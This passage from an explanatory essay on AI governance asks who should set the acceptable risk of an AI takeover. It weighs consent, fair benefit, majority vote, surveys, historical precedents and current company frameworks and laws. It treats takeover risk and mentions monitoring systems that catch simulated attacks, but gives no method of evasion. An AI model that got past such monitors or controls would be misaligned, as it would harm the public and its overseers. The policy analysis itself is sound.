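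A strict consent rule for AI would give every person alive a veto. If 99.9% of humanity agreed to a project that might end in a takeover, about eight million people would still have refused. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and can't give informed consent. A company building superintelligence can't limit the danger to people who accept it, the way a surgeon can operate only on patients who consent.

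The rule would therefore forbid any project with an appreciable risk of takeover, which some people would welcome. But it would also forbid every other activity that puts any risk on everyone, including bringing rocks back from Mars, and few people would apply it that consistently.

### Fair shares of the benefit

Hansson considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian can tolerate other people's driving because the same roads bring food, ambulances and visitors, and because the pedestrian may drive tomorrow. Nobody asked the pedestrian, but a reasonable person in that position would probably have consented, which philosophers call hypothetical consent.

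This condition is easier to meet than unanimous agreement, but it still requires each person to gain, so an average benefit isn't enough. The young have more years to lose than the old. If AI added five years to everyone's life at a 10% risk of death, most old people would have a longer life expectancy, but most children would not.

The shares would also have to be secure, and nobody has guaranteed them so far. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), and a large majority worried that some members of the public would benefit more than others. Governments could, for example, promise everyone access to new medicines before allowing a dangerous project. But if the project ended in a takeover, there might be no government left to keep the promise.

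Some people would also refuse a generous share of the benefits. A parent who cares more about humanity's future than about living to 150 may reasonably reject a gamble that would raise their own life expectancy. Hypothetical consent works well for roads because most people want similar things from them, but it works less well for risks that could leave no one alive in a century.

### Majority decision

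Democracies usually settle disagreements about public risks by voting, either directly or through elected representatives. Starr wanted them to set risk limits the same way. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he saw technical experts making such decisions themselves as a sign of autocracy.

It is unclear who should vote on whether to accept the risk of an AI takeover. The US Congress represents about 4% of the people a takeover would affect. No institution could hold a binding vote of all humanity, and even that vote would exclude people not yet born.

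Majority rule is also fairer when the losing side can try again. Voters who oppose a nuclear power station can elect a new government to close it, but they couldn't reverse an AI takeover.

Most democracies also limit what a majority may do to a minority. Britain's ceiling on individual risk, for example, protects people who live beside a factory. A similar rule for AI would let elected governments weigh its benefits only if each person's risk was below a fixed ceiling. Hubinger's estimate is far above Britain's ceiling, so if it is right, a majority vote would not be enough to make the risk acceptable under that rule.

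### What surveys have asked

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. The voters were also keener than the experts to slow AI development.

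The people who build AI tend to expect more benefit from it than the public does. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. More than a third of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is rough, because one sample was international and the other British. Still, AI researchers would probably set a looser limit on risk than the public would.

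Most of the researchers were probably not considering extinction when they answered. Only 3% named it or a similar disaster as their greatest worry about AI, while far more named malicious use or misinformation.

Neither survey asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for AI's benefits, and no well-known poll seems to have done so. Häggström's belief that most people would refuse even a 1% risk is therefore still a guess. Such a poll would be hard to interpret, since even AI researchers' estimates of the risk changed with the wording of the question. But pollsters could use the 1978 study's method by giving people an estimate of the risk and asking how many times safer AI would have to be before they would accept it.

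### The deaths that a halt would allow

The objection that people haven't consented to AI development also applies to stopping it. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, a ban imposed without everyone's consent would leave some people to die who would have accepted the risk.

One reply is that building a dangerous machine imposes a new risk, while a halt only leaves people with the risks they already had. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But a ban does more than fail to save people, because it stops others from developing a cure, so the moral difference is real but smaller than supporters of a ban sometimes suggest.

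Medicine is a closer comparison. Regulators keep new drugs off the market until tests show they are safe, and some patients die waiting. Many countries let dying patients try an unapproved drug, because the danger falls mainly on the patient. Hurrying superintelligence for a patient's sake would put everyone else at risk too, so the reason for the exception doesn't apply.

The number of people who would die during a delay also matters. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than were lost during it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. (Bostrom's model counts years of life and assumes a higher death rate, so it requires a larger reduction.) If the delay lowered the risk by less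 than that, or AI companies made no use of the extra time, the people who would die during the delay would have good reason to object to it.

A government can also end a halt if it proves to be a mistake. This does nothing for those who have already died, but it gives the survivors a choice they would lose in a takeover. A halt is therefore easier to justify, even though both courses lack consent. The case for it is much stronger if it has a fixed purpose and regular votes on whether to continue.

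### Who decided in earlier cases

In 1945, a small group of scientists and officials decided in secret that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was low enough to go ahead with the first nuclear test. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the idea had got into a document in Washington, and that every so often an official there would notice it and ask about it again. The physicists' answer was right, but nobody outside the project could check it.

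The collider laboratories were more open. Brookhaven's committee published its report, which let Kent find mistakes in it. But the laboratory's director chose the reviewers, and the machine was due to start the following year. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable risks well before any dangerous experiment, and wanted experts "with no stake in the experiments" to take part in the debate.

Biologists worried about recombinant DNA stopped work before they knew whether it was dangerous. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him to wait. Berg's committee then called for the 1974 moratorium. The conference that followed at Asilomar, California, included scientists, lawyers and policymakers, and the organizers invited 12 journalists. The US National Institutes of Health then required the researchers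 it funded to follow the conference's guidelines.

But the scientists whose work was in question still had most of the influence. *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, pointed out that estimates of the benefits and risks were largely speculative, so they depended on how optimistic an expert was about technology and how much the expert's career relied on it. Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks, which suggests that self-interest didn't make its members careless. Researchers with billions of dollars invested in their experiments might have found it harder to stop.

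Astronomers have discussed letting the whole world decide whether to send powerful messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations. Some want to send them, and others fear that a hostile civilisation might answer. In 2007, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body "broadly representative of Humankind" should make the decision. The principle was never adopted, and enthusiasts sent another message as recently as 2017. Transmitting a message costs little, so even a formal rule would have been hard to enforce. Training a frontier AI model takes enormous data centres, which governments could monitor much more easily.

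### Who sets the limit for AI in December 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union also said they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. That summit ended in February 2025 without agreement on any thresholds. The table shows who decides under the main rules and proposals.

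| Rule or proposal | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Numerical limit on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, 2025 versions | The developer | None |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which the state can fine for breaking its own framework | None |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer, with outside auditors | None reported |
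| Bills before the US Congress | Mainly a new federal regulator | None reported |

AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them and found none that stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both probability and severity of harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what chance of it would be too high. xAI gave a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gave none for loss of control.

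Google DeepMind went further and said explicitly that it did not attach risk acceptance criteria to its capability thresholds for misaligned AI, which it called "exploratory". That may be more honest than inventing a number, but it means the company doesn't state in its framework how much of this risk it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues also found that the companies said almost nothing about consulting outside experts or the public on how much risk to take. Most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, so the details may have changed.

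A capability threshold still implies a level of acceptable risk. A company that releases a model after its monitoring system catches 99% of simulated attacks has accepted whatever danger the missed 1% poses. But people outside the company can't tell how great that danger is, so they can't object that it is too great.

AI companies often judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues compare this with a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The rule works for trains because existing trains are already fairly safe and the standard doesn't change. AI companies choose different baselines and change them as models improve, so the total risk can keep growing even though each new model looks acceptable.

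The EU's code lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. They must also define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Regulators can challenge a weak explanation, which makes the code stricter than a voluntary promise. California's law depends more on the company, because vague commitments are hard to violate. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

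In the White House accord, six companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could include a risk limit. Without a limit, auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures but not whether the risk is low enough.

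The three bills compared in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) would move more of the decision to government. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, much as a reactor needs a licence. As reported, none of the three sets a probability of disaster above which the government would block a model. The new regulator would probably have to work that out itself, as the NRC did for reactors. The NRC adopted its final goals seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island.
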